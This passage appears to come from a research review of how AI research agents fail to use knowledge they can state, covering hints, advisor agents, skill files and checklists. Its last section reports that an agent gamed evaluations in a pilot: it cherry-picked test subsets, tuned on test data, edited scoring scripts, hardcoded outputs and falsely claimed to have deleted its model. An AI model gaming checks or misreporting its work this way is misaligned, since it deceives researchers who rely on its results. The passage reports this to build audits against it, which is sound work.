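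The explanation from training has only indirect support. It predicts that the same model will explore less after being rewarded than before. In Schmied's bandit experiments, rewards made the models explore more, while the imitators in Chen's experiments ended up exploring less than UCB. The effect seems to depend on what is rewarded and how long the game lasts. These experiments don't reproduce the training of commercial research agents, so they can't show whether that training taught the agents to prefer safe, incremental steps.

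### Larger models, longer reasoning and real research

Larger models store more knowledge but still fail to use some of it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the larger models had far fewer encoding failures, and a larger share of their remaining errors came from failed recall. On bandits with ten buttons, Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters both tried 65% of the buttons, while the smallest tried 40%. Cheng and colleagues repeated their probes on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and again found the two directions almost at right angles, though the same doubts about that measure apply. In the stock simulation, four much stronger models from 2026 noticed nearly the same share of problems but differed widely in skill.

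Reasoning before acting generally helps. It helped models recall many of the facts they couldn't recall directly, and it narrowed the belief-action gap in the maze. Without written reasoning, all three Gemma 2 models tried only about 25% of the ten buttons. Doubling the reasoning allowed during training, from 256 to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), made the 2-billion-parameter model perform as well as the fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter one. But GPT-5.4's lower pass rate on KWBench at its highest reasoning setting suggests that more reasoning isn't always better. In the maze, about half of the reasoning came after the model's preference had settled, so that part rarely changed the choice.

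There are good reasons to doubt that results from bandits and mazes carry over to research. The prompt lists the bandit's buttons, and the maze has only four moves, so the model never has to come up with options, as a research agent does. A bandit also gives a reward after every press, and a formula gives the recommended choice. A research agent may wait hours for a result and still be unable to tell whether a technique failed or its own code was wrong.

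Trying something new can also take a much larger share of a research run than of the game. One press uses a fiftieth of the game, while training a new architecture could take a large part of a 12-hour run. An agent that keeps tuning a method that works may be greedy in the same way as Gemma, or it may have judged correctly that it has no time for anything else.

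## How much does naming the technique change what an agent does?

A prompt that names a technique is meant only to remind an agent of a technique it can already state, but real prompts often add new information. Researchers have varied the help agents get in several ways, but mostly without first checking what the models could state, so it takes some work to tell whether the help reminded a model of what it knew or gave it new information.

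*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* reports the largest of these experiments, in which a coding agent can use specialist models that other scientists have trained. In the first task, the agent looks for promoters among 613 human DNA sequences, and the specialist is DNABERT-2, a model pretrained on DNA. In the second, it predicts how 300 RNA molecules fold. In the third, it uses images to estimate the redshift of 20 galaxies, which is how far the expansion of the universe has stretched their light. The last task is 152 multiple-choice astronomy questions.

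The specialists' files are in the agent's workspace, each with a short note that names the model and links to its paper and code. The agent has to decide which specialist to use, if any, and write the code to run it. It also gets one of four levels of information. On the galaxy task, the first level adds nothing. The second adds only that AstroCLIP is the relevant model, so this step comes closest to a pure reminder. The third adds code for loading and calling AstroCLIP, with a warning that it crashes on a single image. The fourth adds a full recipe for adjusting and cropping the images and estimating each redshift from the 64 most similar galaxies in a catalogue of known redshifts.

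The researchers also varied the model size (three versions of Qwen3.5), the time limit (5, 10 or 20 minutes), whether the agent wrote out its reasoning, and how firmly they asked it in the prompt to check its work. This gave 432 configurations. They ran each one five times on each task, for 8,640 runs in total.

On the three tasks where the specialist is better than the language model, they measured the share of the gap that the agent closes:

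G = (S − B) / (R − B)

Here S is the agent's score, B is the score of the language model answering alone, and R is the specialist's score. If G is 0, the agent did no better than the model alone, and if G is 1, it matched the specialist. On the promoter task, where random guessing scores about 0 and perfect answers score 1, the model alone scored −0.030, the specialist 0.746 and the agents 0.625 on average:

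G = (0.625 + 0.030) / (0.746 + 0.030) = 0.655 / 0.776 = 0.84

The agents therefore closed 84% of the gap.

### The name alone did little

The table shows what each level of information added on the galaxy task. G is a simple average over the three time limits. The last column gives the share of completed runs that clearly beat guessing, as a range where it varied between time limits.

| What the agent gets | Average G | Runs that clearly beat guessing |
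|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.63 | 8–11% |
| The specialist's name | 0.63 | 16% |
| The name and how to call the model | 0.63 | 24–34% |
| The full recipe | 1.00 | 100% |

G is a poor guide on this task. The underlying score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every galaxy the average redshift. The language model alone scored −2.701, so low that an agent could get a G of 0.78 by giving every galaxy the average. A G of 0.63 is worse than that. The last column, the share of successful runs, is more useful. Naming AstroCLIP raised that share from about 9% to 16%. This resembles a reminder gain of 7 points, except that nobody tested beforehand whether the models could describe AstroCLIP.

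The gain was small because agents almost always ran AstroCLIP even without the name. They ran it in 99.3% of all runs on this task. A quarter of the runs had no extra information, so agents must have run it in at least 97% of these. The "no information" condition in effect contained a strong hint, since the workspace held only one other specialist at the time and the note on AstroCLIP describes it as a model for galaxies.

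Most agents went wrong in preparing the images. AstroCLIP needs a particular brightness adjustment and crop, and without them its outputs for different galaxies are almost the same. The recipe supplied this step, and every completed run that had it matched the specialist's score. This taught the agents something new, since a language model is unlikely to remember how one astronomy model prepares its images. The agents might have found the step by following the links in the note, but they opened any of those pages in only 28.3% of runs, including runs in which they had the recipe and didn't need to look.

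The galaxy task shows that agents can find the right technique unprompted and still fail to use it correctly, and that naming the technique does little to prevent this failure. The task therefore can't show how well a reminder works when an agent has overlooked a technique.

### Information, time and luck

On all three tasks, information had a larger effect on G than anything else the researchers varied. They measured each effect as the difference between the highest and lowest average G, divided by the typical spread between repeated runs. The effect was 1.5 to 1.9 for information, 0.2 to 1.3 for model size, and 0.1 to 0.3 for time. The information effect covers the full range from no help to a full recipe, so it isn't strong evidence that naming the technique helps. On the galaxy task, the average G didn't change until agents were given the recipe.

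Extra time mainly helped agents that knew how to call AstroCLIP. When the time limit on the galaxy task was raised from 5 to 20 minutes, their average score improved from −0.61 to −0.38. The average score of agents with no extra information fell from −0.43 to −0.71, perhaps because they spent the added time on a wrong approach.

For Claude Sonnet 5, which the researchers tested separately, time instead had the largest effect on all three tasks, between 1.6 and 1.9, and information came second. On the promoter task, the effect of information was only 0.5, compared with 1.9 for the largest Qwen model. A stronger model may work out the missing steps given enough time, and so depend less on being told them. But Sonnet's average G over the three tasks was 0.83, slightly below the largest Qwen model's 0.87, so it didn't simply need less help. The limits of 5 to 20 minutes were also very short compared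 with the 12 hours Zhong and colleagues allowed their agents, and time would probably matter less in a longer run.

About 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration, even after the researchers excluded runs that did not clearly beat guessing. On the galaxy task, five runs were far too few to estimate a configuration's average score, because the 95% confidence interval extended in each direction by about 92% of the distance between guessing and the specialist's score. The comparison between levels of information is much more reliable because each level had 540 runs per task.

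### A hint that names a whole family of methods

A prompt can also name a technique much more loosely. In *Agents of Discovery* (Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues, 2026), agents looked for signs of a new particle in simulated Large Hadron Collider collisions.

One file contained 772 collisions that produced the particle among about 121,000 ordinary ones, and a second contained only ordinary ones. The agents had to decide whether the first file contained anything new and score how suspicious each collision was.

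Diefenbacher and colleagues judged the scores by how much they would sharpen a search:

improvement = share of signal kept / √(share of background kept)

If a cut keeps 40% of the collisions with the new particle and 1% of the ordinary ones, the improvement is 0.4 / √0.01, or 4. A value of 1 means no improvement.

GPT-4.1 ran 16 times with each of four versions of the prompt. The default version only described the data and the goal. The second also asked the agent to propose at least five ideas and choose the most promising and unique. The third instead added that machine learning seemed necessary, and the fourth combined this hint with the request for ideas. The default did worst, and asking for ideas did barely better. The machine-learning hint did best on average, slightly ahead of the combined version, though a few unusually good runs raised both averages.

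When asked for unusual ideas, the agent usually came up with the same one. In most of those runs, it saw that the two files looked alike when it compared one variable at a time, and then chose a method for finding collisions that stand out from the rest, typically Isolation Forest. In 11 of the 16 runs with only the machine-learning hint, the agent took a more suitable approach and trained a classifier to tell the mixed file from the file of ordinary collisions. If the classifier can tell them apart, the mixed file probably contains something new.

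Isolation Forest is a machine-learning method, so the hint can't have worked just by reminding the agent of machine learning. It may have helped by suggesting that simple comparisons would fail, which the agent didn't know. Even a hint this vague can therefore give an agent new information about the problem as well as remind it of what it already knows.

With a vague hint, the model also has to come up with the specific technique itself. Physicists call the classifier approach "classification without labels", and they published it before the training cutoffs of all four tested models. Given the same hint, GPT-5 named it in 12 of 16 runs, o4-mini in two of 14, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o in none, though GPT-4.1 often used the approach without naming it. In half of its runs, GPT-5 also left the combined mass of the two particle jets out of the training, a standard precaution that none of the other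 models took. Nobody asked the models about these methods directly, so the results could reflect differences in knowledge as much as in recall. All four models are also now old.

### When the right answer makes the result worse

Giving an agent the complete solution doesn't always help more than giving it a hint. For *InnovatorBench*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) built 20 tasks from published research on language models, such as filtering training data or designing the reward for reinforcement learning. A score near 0 matches a simple baseline, and a score near 80 matches the published solution. They ran Claude Sonnet 4 with and without a description of that solution. They estimated that an experienced researcher who followed it could get about 80% of the score.

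| Area | Without the solution | With the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Loss design | 13.0 | 22.7 |
| Reward design | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| Data construction | 25.5 | 15.2 |
| Data filtering | 30.9 | 16.9 |
| Data augmentation | 22.7 | 1.0 |
| Scaffold construction (writing the software around a model) | 36.6 | 21.0 |
| Weighted average | 24.0 | 13.9 |

Giving the agent the solution helped on the loss and reward tasks, where Wu and colleagues think the hard part is coming up with the method. It made results worse on the other tasks. For the data tasks, they think Sonnet 4 tried to copy a method it couldn't program correctly, and small errors in its training and inference scripts ruined the results. Without the solution, it chose a simpler method that worked. *NatureBench* found the same pattern when two models had to reproduce published methods.

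Sonnet 4 is several generations old, and with 20 tasks in six areas, each row covers only a few tasks. Some of the differences may be luck, but a fall from 22.7 to 1.0 is hard to explain that way. If an agent does worse when given the expert method, its failure to use that method unprompted may not have hurt its performance.

Expert advice can also make newer models perform worse. In *Buildrix*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on eight projects that building engineers had already completed. The engineers then wrote down whatever they thought would help an agent, such as procedures, common mistakes and sample code. Adding this knowledge to an already clear request lowered the average score from 77 to 74 and the share of successful runs from 79% to 68%. Of 142 matched pairs of runs, 40 improved, 59 got worse and 43 stayed the same.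 The average score rose on two of the eight projects and fell on the other six.

One task was to model a heat pump cooling a building. When agents were given the engineer's workflow, 15 of 18 runs followed it step by step and got the engineer's own score of 94.4. Eleven runs that examined the model's errors at each outdoor temperature found a cold-weather operating mode that the engineer's method had missed, and they scored between 99.5 and 100. The advice was sound, but agents that stuck to it stopped looking for anything better. In another task, choosing a simplified thermal model of a building, the advice led agents towards more complicated models and heavier testing, and successful runs fell from 12 of 18 to 6.

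The average fell by only three points, and problems with the test environment caused 15 failures with the advice and 11 without it. Jiang and colleagues, who call their findings preliminary, suggest that expert knowledge helps when it explains what requirements the result must meet and can hurt when it prescribes a method. The heat-pump task fits this pattern well, but eight tasks are too few to establish a rule.

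### A clearer request is a different kind of help

The largest gain in *Buildrix* came from clarifying the task descriptions, not from reminding the agents about engineering or teaching it to them. Jiang and colleagues kept the engineers' first task descriptions, then had a language model question the engineers until the goal, data, output files and scoring rules were clear. On the seven tasks with both versions, the average score rose from 27 to 75, and the share of successful runs from 5% to 76%. Every model improved, with gains ranging from 33 points for Opus 5.5 to 62 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

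These agents mostly had the skills they needed. A language model reviewed the 120 failures on the original requests and attributed 101 to unclear requirements. In one task, all nine runs by Claude models downloaded the right weather data but failed because the scoring script checked for coordinate columns that nobody had told the agents to include.

A hint that gives more than the name of the technique can distort a comparison between agents with and without it. Suppose the prompt that names the technique for the promoter task also mentions the format of the output file. If more runs then succeed, part of the improvement may come from knowing the format rather than from being reminded of the technique. Both versions of the prompt therefore need the same clear description of the goal and the output, so that only the name of the technique differs.

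### Agents tend to use whatever they are offered

The specialist is usually the stronger model, but on the astronomy questions in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, the language model alone answers 96.7% correctly, while the specialist, AstroSage, gets 67.1%. An agent would do best to ignore AstroSage and answer the questions itself. Yet agents used AstroSage in 99.8% of runs, and relying on it lowered their average score to 68.5%, about 28 points below that of the language model alone.

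Unlike most of the evidence on what agents fail to use, this result includes a direct test of knowledge on the same questions. The agents knew the astronomy but set that knowledge aside in favour of a tool that had less of it. Larger models did only a little better, with 71.5% for the largest Qwen model and 62.6% for the smallest. Giving the agents more information didn't help. The score was about 70% with no extra information, 71% with AstroSage's name and 62% with full instructions for running it.

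The researchers suggest that agents may assume a specialist is better than a general model, or may not explore enough to test their own answers. The instructions could also have contributed. They told the agent that some tasks call for "domain expertise you might not already have" and that it should consult authoritative sources rather than guess. An agent following this advice might well treat answering from memory as guessing. The instructions also said that the specialists might not be relevant, so the agents were free to ignore them. Adding a sentence that invites the agent to compare its own answers with the specialist's would show whether a reminder is enough to fix the problem. A tool that let agents check their score raised one model's average by only about two points.

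Models can follow written advice just as uncritically. *AssistedDS* (Luo, Xian and colleagues, 2025), an older test, gave three OpenAI models data for prediction problems, such as estimating house prices, along with advice that was sometimes harmful. Good advice might be to add local school quality to the data, and bad advice to remove the house's location. Each model then wrote a complete program from a single prompt.

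All three models followed the good advice every time. When they got only bad advice, GPT-4o-mini followed all of it, GPT-4o about 91% and o4-mini 60%. Predictions got worse by as much as 32%. When the prompt labeled the good advice harmful and the bad advice helpful, all three models followed every piece of bad advice, and GPT-4o and o4-mini dropped nearly all the good advice.

The good advice in this test gave the models new information by pointing them to useful data that Luo and colleagues had held back in a separate file. The bad advice is more relevant to the gap between stating knowledge and using it. Any of these models could probably have explained that location affects house prices, though Luo and colleagues didn't ask them. If so, a single line of advice made the models act against what they could state. In a similar test with real data, the bad advice came from poorly rated notebooks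 that Luo and colleagues had altered and presented as expert work. One piece of this advice was to leave temperature out of a forecast of bicycle rentals.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because they couldn't run their programs and see the predictions get worse. An agent working in a loop could run the program with and without the location and compare the results. The models are also from 2024 and 2025. The only one of the three trained to reason before answering, o4-mini, resisted bad advice most often. Newer models may resist it better, although agents in *Buildrix* still followed an engineer's workflow closely when a better method was available.

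This obedience makes it harder to interpret an increase in use after a prompt names the technique. The increase shows that the agent can carry out the technique, but not that it would have judged the technique worth using if it had thought of it on its own.

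## Can questions, checklists and skill files bring the knowledge out?

A prompt can name the right technique only if its writer knows which one the task needs, and on a new scientific problem often nobody does. Researchers have therefore tried help that doesn't name a technique, such as an advisor that asks questions, a checklist, or a file of advice on how to do research. This help may improve an agent's results by bringing out knowledge it already had, but the improvement could also come from new information that some of these methods add, or from other changes they make to the run.

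### An advisor that can only ask

*Socrates* (Vrabac, Hebbar and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Hexo.ai, is the most direct attempt to bring the knowledge out. It pairs two agents that both run on Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. The Scientist writes and runs code. The advisor, Socrates, has no tools and may not state facts, propose solutions, recommend techniques or tell the Scientist what to do.

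Before each experiment, the Scientist writes a report with its hypothesis, method and expected result. The advisor replies with questions or approval, and the Scientist can't run the experiment until the advisor approves. The discussion can go on for several rounds, up to a fixed limit. The Scientist keeps its tools throughout, so it can answer a question by running an analysis.

At the end of each session, the system clears the Scientist's context. A new Scientist starts with an empty conversation and reads the code, logs and best score so far from disk, while the advisor retains every earlier discussion. Clearing the context is meant to stop the Scientist from sticking with a stalled approach. Clearing it without asking the questions would also be a good test of whether a long context causes exploration collapse, but Vrabac and colleagues report no such runs.

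The project page for *Socrates* lists its venue as COLM 2026, a language-model conference. The website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, also lists the paper. Both could be right, because ICML's site includes workshop papers.

### A question about a threshold

In one task, the agent has to predict from tracking data and video whether American football players are in contact. Its classifier gives a probability of contact, and any probability above a chosen threshold, such as 0.3, counts as contact. The score is a correlation called MCC, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses.

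Working alone, the Scientist chose the threshold that scored best on the validation data. It was then evaluated on the same data, so its validation score of 0.557 was too high. Its test score was only 0.198.

In the run with the advisor, Socrates asked, "who chose the threshold 0.3, and how?" The Scientist then had to choose the threshold using only the training data. It scored 0.639 on the validation data and 0.584 on the test data. Haiku can very probably explain why a setting shouldn't be evaluated on the data used to choose it, so the question seems to have led it to act on knowledge it could already state.

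The threshold is probably only part of the explanation. Choosing a threshold on validation data is common practice, and Zhong and colleagues did so for one of their own benchmarks. Fitting a single number rarely inflates a score this much, so something else may also have gone wrong in the lone run. The Scientist with the advisor also expanded its inputs from 10 features to 18 and used boosted decision trees, while the lone Scientist used random forests in all nine of its experiments.

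Another exchange is a clearer case of knowledge left unused. In a task to tell icebergs from ships in radar images, the advisor asked whether the Scientist's strategy aimed to close the gap in its results. The Scientist replied that it had been avoiding deep learning since an earlier GPU error, and it then built features suited to the problem. It had apparently thought of deep learning but rejected it for a poor reason, so the problem was how it chose a method rather than whether it could recall one.

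On a task about how quickly RNA breaks down, the Scientist's model did much better on training data than on validation data. The Scientist wanted to switch algorithms, but the advisor asked, "is this overfitting, distribution shift, or something else?" The Scientist then checked the model's features and found that 512 of the 963 had no influence on the predictions. The gap between training and validation fell from 80.5% to 27.6%.

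### Encouragement did nearly as well

Vrabac and colleagues ran each task under three conditions, with six hours per run. The Scientist worked alone, with Socrates, or with an agent that only gave encouragement, such as "please continue to iterate and improve". The encouraging agent matched Socrates in the number of tokens and the pattern of turns, so it controls for the effect of having a conversation partner.

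| Task | Alone | Encouragement | Questions | Gain from questions over working alone | Gain from questions over encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icebergs in radar images | 0.255 | 0.251 | 0.229 | 10.5% | 8.9% |
| RNA breakdown | 0.389 | 0.308 | 0.294 | 24.4% | 4.7% |
| Pressure in a ventilator | 1.534 | 0.815 | 0.853 | 44.4% | −4.5% |
| Contact in football | 0.198 | 0.537 | 0.584 | 195.4% | 8.8% |
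| Position of a smartphone | 6.285 | 5.993 | 5.984 | 4.8% | 0.2% |

These are test scores, and lower is better except in football. The headline mean gain over the lone Scientist is 55.9%. Most of that comes from football, where the lone run scored so low that any decent score would be a large percentage gain. Without football, the mean gain is 21%.

Comparing the questions with encouragement gives a better measure of what the questions themselves add, and the mean gain is about 3.6%. Encouragement alone beat the lone Scientist by about 49% on average, so most of the improvement did not require questions.

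Two of the lone Scientist's runs went badly wrong, which is a more plausible explanation for the gap than the advice to "please continue". On the ventilator task, the lone Scientist built a feature from the pressure it was supposed to predict. The feature was available in training but not in the test, and the model's error rose from 0.008 on the validation data to 1.534 on the test data. The encouraged Scientist scored far better on both this task and football. With one run per condition, we can't tell whether encouragement prevented these mistakes or whether a second lone run would have avoided them too.

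Vrabac and colleagues did measure luck on the smartphone task, with ten lone runs that averaged 4.07 with a standard deviation of 0.63. They write that the Socrates run, at 3.47, was below the mean minus one standard deviation. That value is 3.44, so 3.47 is slightly above it. If the lone runs follow a bell curve, about one in six would do at least as well as the run with questions. (These figures don't match the test scores of around 6 in the table, so they presumably come from validation data.)

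The standard deviation was 15.5% of the mean, which is larger than any of the five gains over encouragement. Results may vary less on the other tasks, but nobody has measured that. Vrabac and colleagues accept that the sizes of their gains will fluctuate. They claim only that the order is reproducible, with questions at least as good as encouragement and both better than working alone, but their ventilator result does not follow that order.

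The evidence that Haiku already had the relevant knowledge is also incomplete. Vrabac and colleagues motivate their experiment by noting that frontier models score more than 88% on the machine-learning part of a multiple-choice exam, but the best agent wins at least a bronze medal in only 16.9% of the contests in MLE-bench. The five tasks in the experiment come from this benchmark, which consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site for prediction competitions.

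These are two different tests, so the difference between the scores isn't an application gap. The 16.9% is also out of date. The benchmark's original paper reported it for o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model. Later agents won medals in 47.7% of the contests in MLE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, though the two figures aren't directly comparable.

### Can a question carry information?

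Examples from Vrabac and colleagues suggest that the advisor can give the Scientist new information, although they argue in their slides that it "cannot transfer information" and that any improvement must therefore come from what the Scientist already knows. In one example, the advisor mentions that an earlier attempt with pretrained models transferred poorly to this data, and asks what makes the new plan different. The Scientist's context has just been cleared, so it may well not know about that attempt.

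Questions can also contain much of their own answer. The advisor's question "Is this overfitting, distribution shift, or something else?" names two possible diagnoses, so it is close to a naming prompt. Its question about how many features have zero importance reveals which analysis to run. The approval gate adds further hints, because an advisor that keeps asking about the threshold and withholds approval is in effect telling the Scientist that the threshold is wrong.

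Some of this leakage doesn't weaken the main claim. Both agents run on Haiku, so a question that draws on general knowledge about overfitting shows that Haiku had that knowledge and that the lone Scientist didn't use it. In that case, the advisor helps by reading the plan and recognizing what to doubt. Tang and colleagues found something similar in their safety study, when the same model reviewed an agent's actions before they took effect. Facts from earlier sessions are different, because they come from experiments rather than training, and a better logbook might provide them just as well.

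The control doesn't separate these possibilities. Vrabac and colleagues list the approval gate and the advisor's lasting memory only in the Socrates condition. If the encouraging agent lacked them, even the 3.6% may not come from the questions. A fairer control would keep the memory and the gate but replace the questions with ones written for a different task.

They also leave open what happens when the advisor asks naive or misleading questions, though they expect less harm than one might fear because the Scientist still draws its own conclusions. That seems optimistic, since the models in Luo and colleagues' test readily followed bad advice.

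Some independent evidence suggests that an outside reader helps more than self-criticism. One abstract in the SCALE Workshop's *Accepted Papers* (2026) describes agents that write research reports and then revise them. When the agents revised without feedback, their reports started meeting some grading criteria and stopped meeting others at nearly equal rates. One round of guidance about gaps in their research raised their scores by 11 to 15 points. However, the guidance was based on which criteria the reports had failed, so it gave the agents some information about the grading. Further rounds added little, because agents that rewrote the whole report stopped meeting up to 24% of the criteria they had already met.

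### Three files of advice on doing research

Zhong and colleagues tried to change how an agent works without adding an advisor. They had found that agents mistake standard techniques for new ideas, leave GPUs idle and fall into exploration collapse, so they wrote a skill file for each problem. None of the three files contains instructions specific to a benchmark or a scientific field.

The agent uses the research-ideation file at the start of a run. The file gives it the persona of a "crazy research scientist" who despises hyperparameter tuning and wants only breakthroughs. The agent then sends out four subagents to review the literature, two for the scientific field and two for machine learning in general. The main agent must wait for their reports without looking at the code, which should keep it from anchoring on the published model.

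The agent then sorts its ideas into two tiers. Tier 1 is for risky ideas that could bring large gains, such as rebuilding the model around the structure of the data. Tier 2 is for modest changes with good support in the literature. For each Tier 1 idea, the agent writes down what it expects to happen and why, and checks whether the idea is really just a hyperparameter change.

The experiment-management file requires the agent to run Tier 1 experiments before any from Tier 2, and to fill every GPU with them in the first round. The agent must test new code briefly before starting a long run, and it may abandon a failed idea only if it can explain why the idea can't work. The last rule could help prevent failures like the one in the iceberg task, where the Scientist dropped deep learning after a technical error.

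Once an hour, the agent has to stop and answer the checklist's questions about its own conduct. One is "Would a domain expert be interested in what I'm currently trying?" The agent also has to say whether it tried all its Tier 1 ideas, and whether it looked for the cause of a failure or just retreated to something safer. If the answers show that it has drifted into small adjustments, it has to make a new plan.

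This is a form of self-criticism, which helped the report-writing agents little. But those agents had no guidance on what to look for, whereas the checklist covers specific habits that Zhong and colleagues had seen in earlier runs.

### Gains on most benchmarks, but not for both agents

With the files, Opus's mean improvement over the published models rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and Codex's rose from 4.4% to 8.1%. The median for Opus rose much less, from about 5.6% to 8.5%. Five of the 20 benchmarks account for about two-thirds of Opus's total increase. On the genomics benchmark, the improvement rose from 6.1% to 9.9%.

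Opus did better with the files on 18 benchmarks. Codex did better on 12 and worse on eight, and nearly half of its total increase came from Mars-Bench. With the files, Codex was below the published model on five benchmarks, including drops of 10% on classifying minerals and 12.8% on the electricity grid. Zhong and colleagues designed the files around Claude Code's behaviour and then adapted them for Codex, which may explain the difference.

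Each result with the files comes from a single run, so luck is a concern here too. Zhong and colleagues also ran Opus four times without the files on each of six benchmarks, which allows a rough check. The run with the files beat all four on every benchmark. On the dark-matter benchmark, for example, it improved on the published model by 30%, compared with 7.1 to 7.8% for the other four. If the files made no difference, the run with them would be the best of the five about one time in five on each benchmark, and on all six only once in 15,625. The files almost certainly helped Opus, at least on the benchmarks that inspired them, but Zhong and colleagues warn that the gains may not carry over to others.

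### What changed on the electricity grid

The kind of idea Opus used changed most on PFDelta, the electricity benchmark. Without the files, Opus kept training on solved examples and added the power balance loss as an extra term. With the files, it made this loss the main training objective, because the loss follows from Kirchhoff's circuit laws and can be calculated without a solved example. It then took the network's prediction as a starting point and adjusted the voltages until the physical equations nearly balanced. The loss was 0.04 with the files and 0.14 without them.

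Opus can almost certainly state Kirchhoff's laws when asked, so this may be the clearest example in AGENT4SCI of scientific knowledge that an agent didn't use until something prompted it. But Opus also had new literature reviews to draw on, and some of the gain may come from extra computation in the last step, which PFDelta doesn't measure. On grids this small, a standard equation solver finds the exact answer. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent could get a near-perfect score just by calling the solver, because the benchmark ignores how long a prediction takes. Adjusting the voltages does part of what the solver does.

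They closed this loophole in their three-day runs, which used a grid with 2,000 connection points and penalised slow predictions. Codex, with the files, spent about the first day on loss functions and architectures. It then had the network produce a first guess and ran up to four solver steps, depending on how far off the guess was. This cut the loss by 99.5%. The standard solver they compared it with takes 50 steps. Yet in the earlier 12-hour run on the original problem, the same agent with the same files did worse than the published model.

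Results on the forest-carbon benchmark were just as erratic. In its 12-hour run with the files, Opus replaced a model that forecasts one step at a time with one that forecasts everything in a single pass, and the error fell by 35.3%. In the three-day run, neither agent found this idea again. Opus reduced the error by 8.8%. Codex's ensemble of dozens of models cut the validation error by 37% but did 25% worse than the published model on the test data. So the files made good ideas more likely, but the agents still didn't find them reliably, even with more time.

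### Reading, reminding or better use of the GPUs

Zhong and colleagues tested the three files only as a set, so it is unclear why the mean doubled. The subagents may have found methods or pretrained models that Opus didn't know about. The persona and the hourly questions may have led Opus to use knowledge it already had. Or the experiment-management file may have helped by letting Opus run more experiments in 12 hours.

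Only the second of these would narrow the application gap. The literature search is the biggest obstacle to measuring this effect, because a model can learn new things from reading as well as be reminded of what it already knows. Running the ideation file with the search turned off would remove most of that problem, and running the checklist alone would show whether reminders are enough to prevent exploration collapse. It would also help to ask Opus, before it reads anything, how to train a model for the grid problem without solved examples.

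### Past cases against a plain checklist

A checklist can list the steps of a particular job instead of asking an agent about its habits. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared this simpler kind of checklist with a more elaborate method, case-based learning, in which the agent stores what it learned from earlier jobs and receives the relevant parts with each new one. The store holds facts about the field, rules drawn from past failures, methods that worked, and an ordering of past cases from easy to hard.

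The test had six kinds of task, each with 15 prompts. In one, the model had to explain why the reward kept rising in a training run while people liked the results less. Ma and colleagues compared case-based learning with a hand-written checklist, a set of general rules, a few worked examples, and no help.

Case-based learning scored 4.0 with a 100% success rate on all six tasks. On the training problem, the checklist scored 3.8 and also succeeded every time, so the stored cases added little. The difference was much larger on more open tasks, such as managing a group of agents that make scientific discoveries, where the best of the other methods scored 1.3 and succeeded 27% of the time. A checklist seems to work well when someone can list the important steps in advance, and poorly when the hard part is working out what the steps are.

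Perfect scores on every task are a reason for caution, however. The stored experience came from the same six projects as the test tasks, so the model may have learned from it which points would score well. Ma and colleagues say that it helped the model cover the points their evaluator emphasises. The model also only had to write an analysis and a proposed solution. Nobody checked whether it would carry out its own advice, so the test is closer to a direct question than to agent work.

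In a further test on two tasks, Ma and colleagues removed one part of the store at a time. Removing the facts about the field lowered the score most, to 3.0, close to the 2.9 for general rules. Removing any other part lowered it slightly less, to between 3.2 and 3.4. This suggests that the method works at least partly by giving the model new knowledge, not only by prompting it to use knowledge it already has.

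### What each method costs and where it fits

A plain checklist adds the least overhead, since it is only a short text in the prompt. It suits routine steps that an agent knows but skips, such as checking that every input will be available at test time. That check would have caught the lone Scientist's mistake on the ventilator task. A checklist only helps with steps that somebody thought to include.

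A questioning advisor requires a second agent and a discussion before every experiment. It seems most worthwhile when experiments are expensive and a flawed plan could spoil all of them. On the iceberg task, the Scientist with the advisor got a better result from nine experiments than the lone Scientist got from 16. Vrabac and colleagues attribute the advisor's worse result on the ventilator task to the discussion, which left less time to try more models. That is plausible, although the encouraging agent was supposed to use as many tokens and turns as the advisor. The researchers expect the benefit to shrink with stronger models, but nobody has yet tested the method on one.

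Skill files suit long runs in which the agent has plenty of ideas but keeps returning to the safe ones. They take effort to write, and the bold ideas they encourage can lead to slow models. On some of the image benchmarks, Opus's solutions with the files took more than ten times as long to make a prediction as the published models, for only modest gains in accuracy. On the forest-carbon benchmark, though, the better solution took under 6 GPU-hours to train, compared with about 49 for the ensemble Opus had built without the files.

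The wrong file can also make performance worse. In another study from the SCALE Workshop, giving models instructions meant for a different kind of task lowered their accuracy in mathematics by 40 points. Codex's losses were milder, but they are a reason to retest files written for one agent before another uses them.

Case-based learning used about 129,000 tokens per answer on average. Most of these must be input tokens, because the answers took only about 25 seconds. Ma and colleagues give no token counts for the checklist or the other methods, so it isn't clear how many tokens the stored cases add. The method also needs similar past jobs to draw on. It makes most sense for repeated work that depends on local facts, such as which documents in a company's system an employee is allowed to see. A model can't recall facts like these from training, so questioning it wouldn't bring them out.

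## How can one check that an agent really applied a technique?

Checking whether an agent applied a technique starts before the run, when experts list the techniques that fit the task and the model answers questions about each one in a separate session. After the run, a reviewer reads the code and logs to check whether each technique ran and whether the agent programmed it correctly, then removes the technique to see whether the result changes. The final score and the agent's closing summary can both mislead, though they are much quicker to read.

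### Why the score and the summary aren't enough

Zhong and colleagues ran into this problem in a pilot for AGENT4SCI, in which an agent worked on 12 tasks from five scientific benchmarks using the original papers, code and data. The agent gamed the evaluation on five of the 12 tasks. The researchers saw four kinds of gaming: reporting a score from only a favourable part of the test set, using test data to choose a model or its settings, changing the official measure or the evaluation script, and writing final outputs straight into the program. They also counted copying predictions from an earlier run and claiming to have deleted the real model by accident as examples of the last kind.

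They point out that an agent can game a score without bad intent. Published research code often lacks a fixed test set or a clear definition of the measure, so an agent trying hard to raise its score can easily end up taking a shortcut. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate how common gaming is, but five cases are plenty of reason not to accept the score an agent reports for itself.

For the main study, they therefore withheld the test data from the working agent and had a second agent score its models in a separate environment with no shared files. A third agent checked the logs and code for cheating and flagged none of the runs.

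The researchers also tested the auditors. Claude, Codex and Gemini each audited the same 40 trajectories again and agreed that all were clean, and all three caught the gaming in each of the five bad pilot runs. People read 15 of the reports on clean runs and agreed with every verdict.

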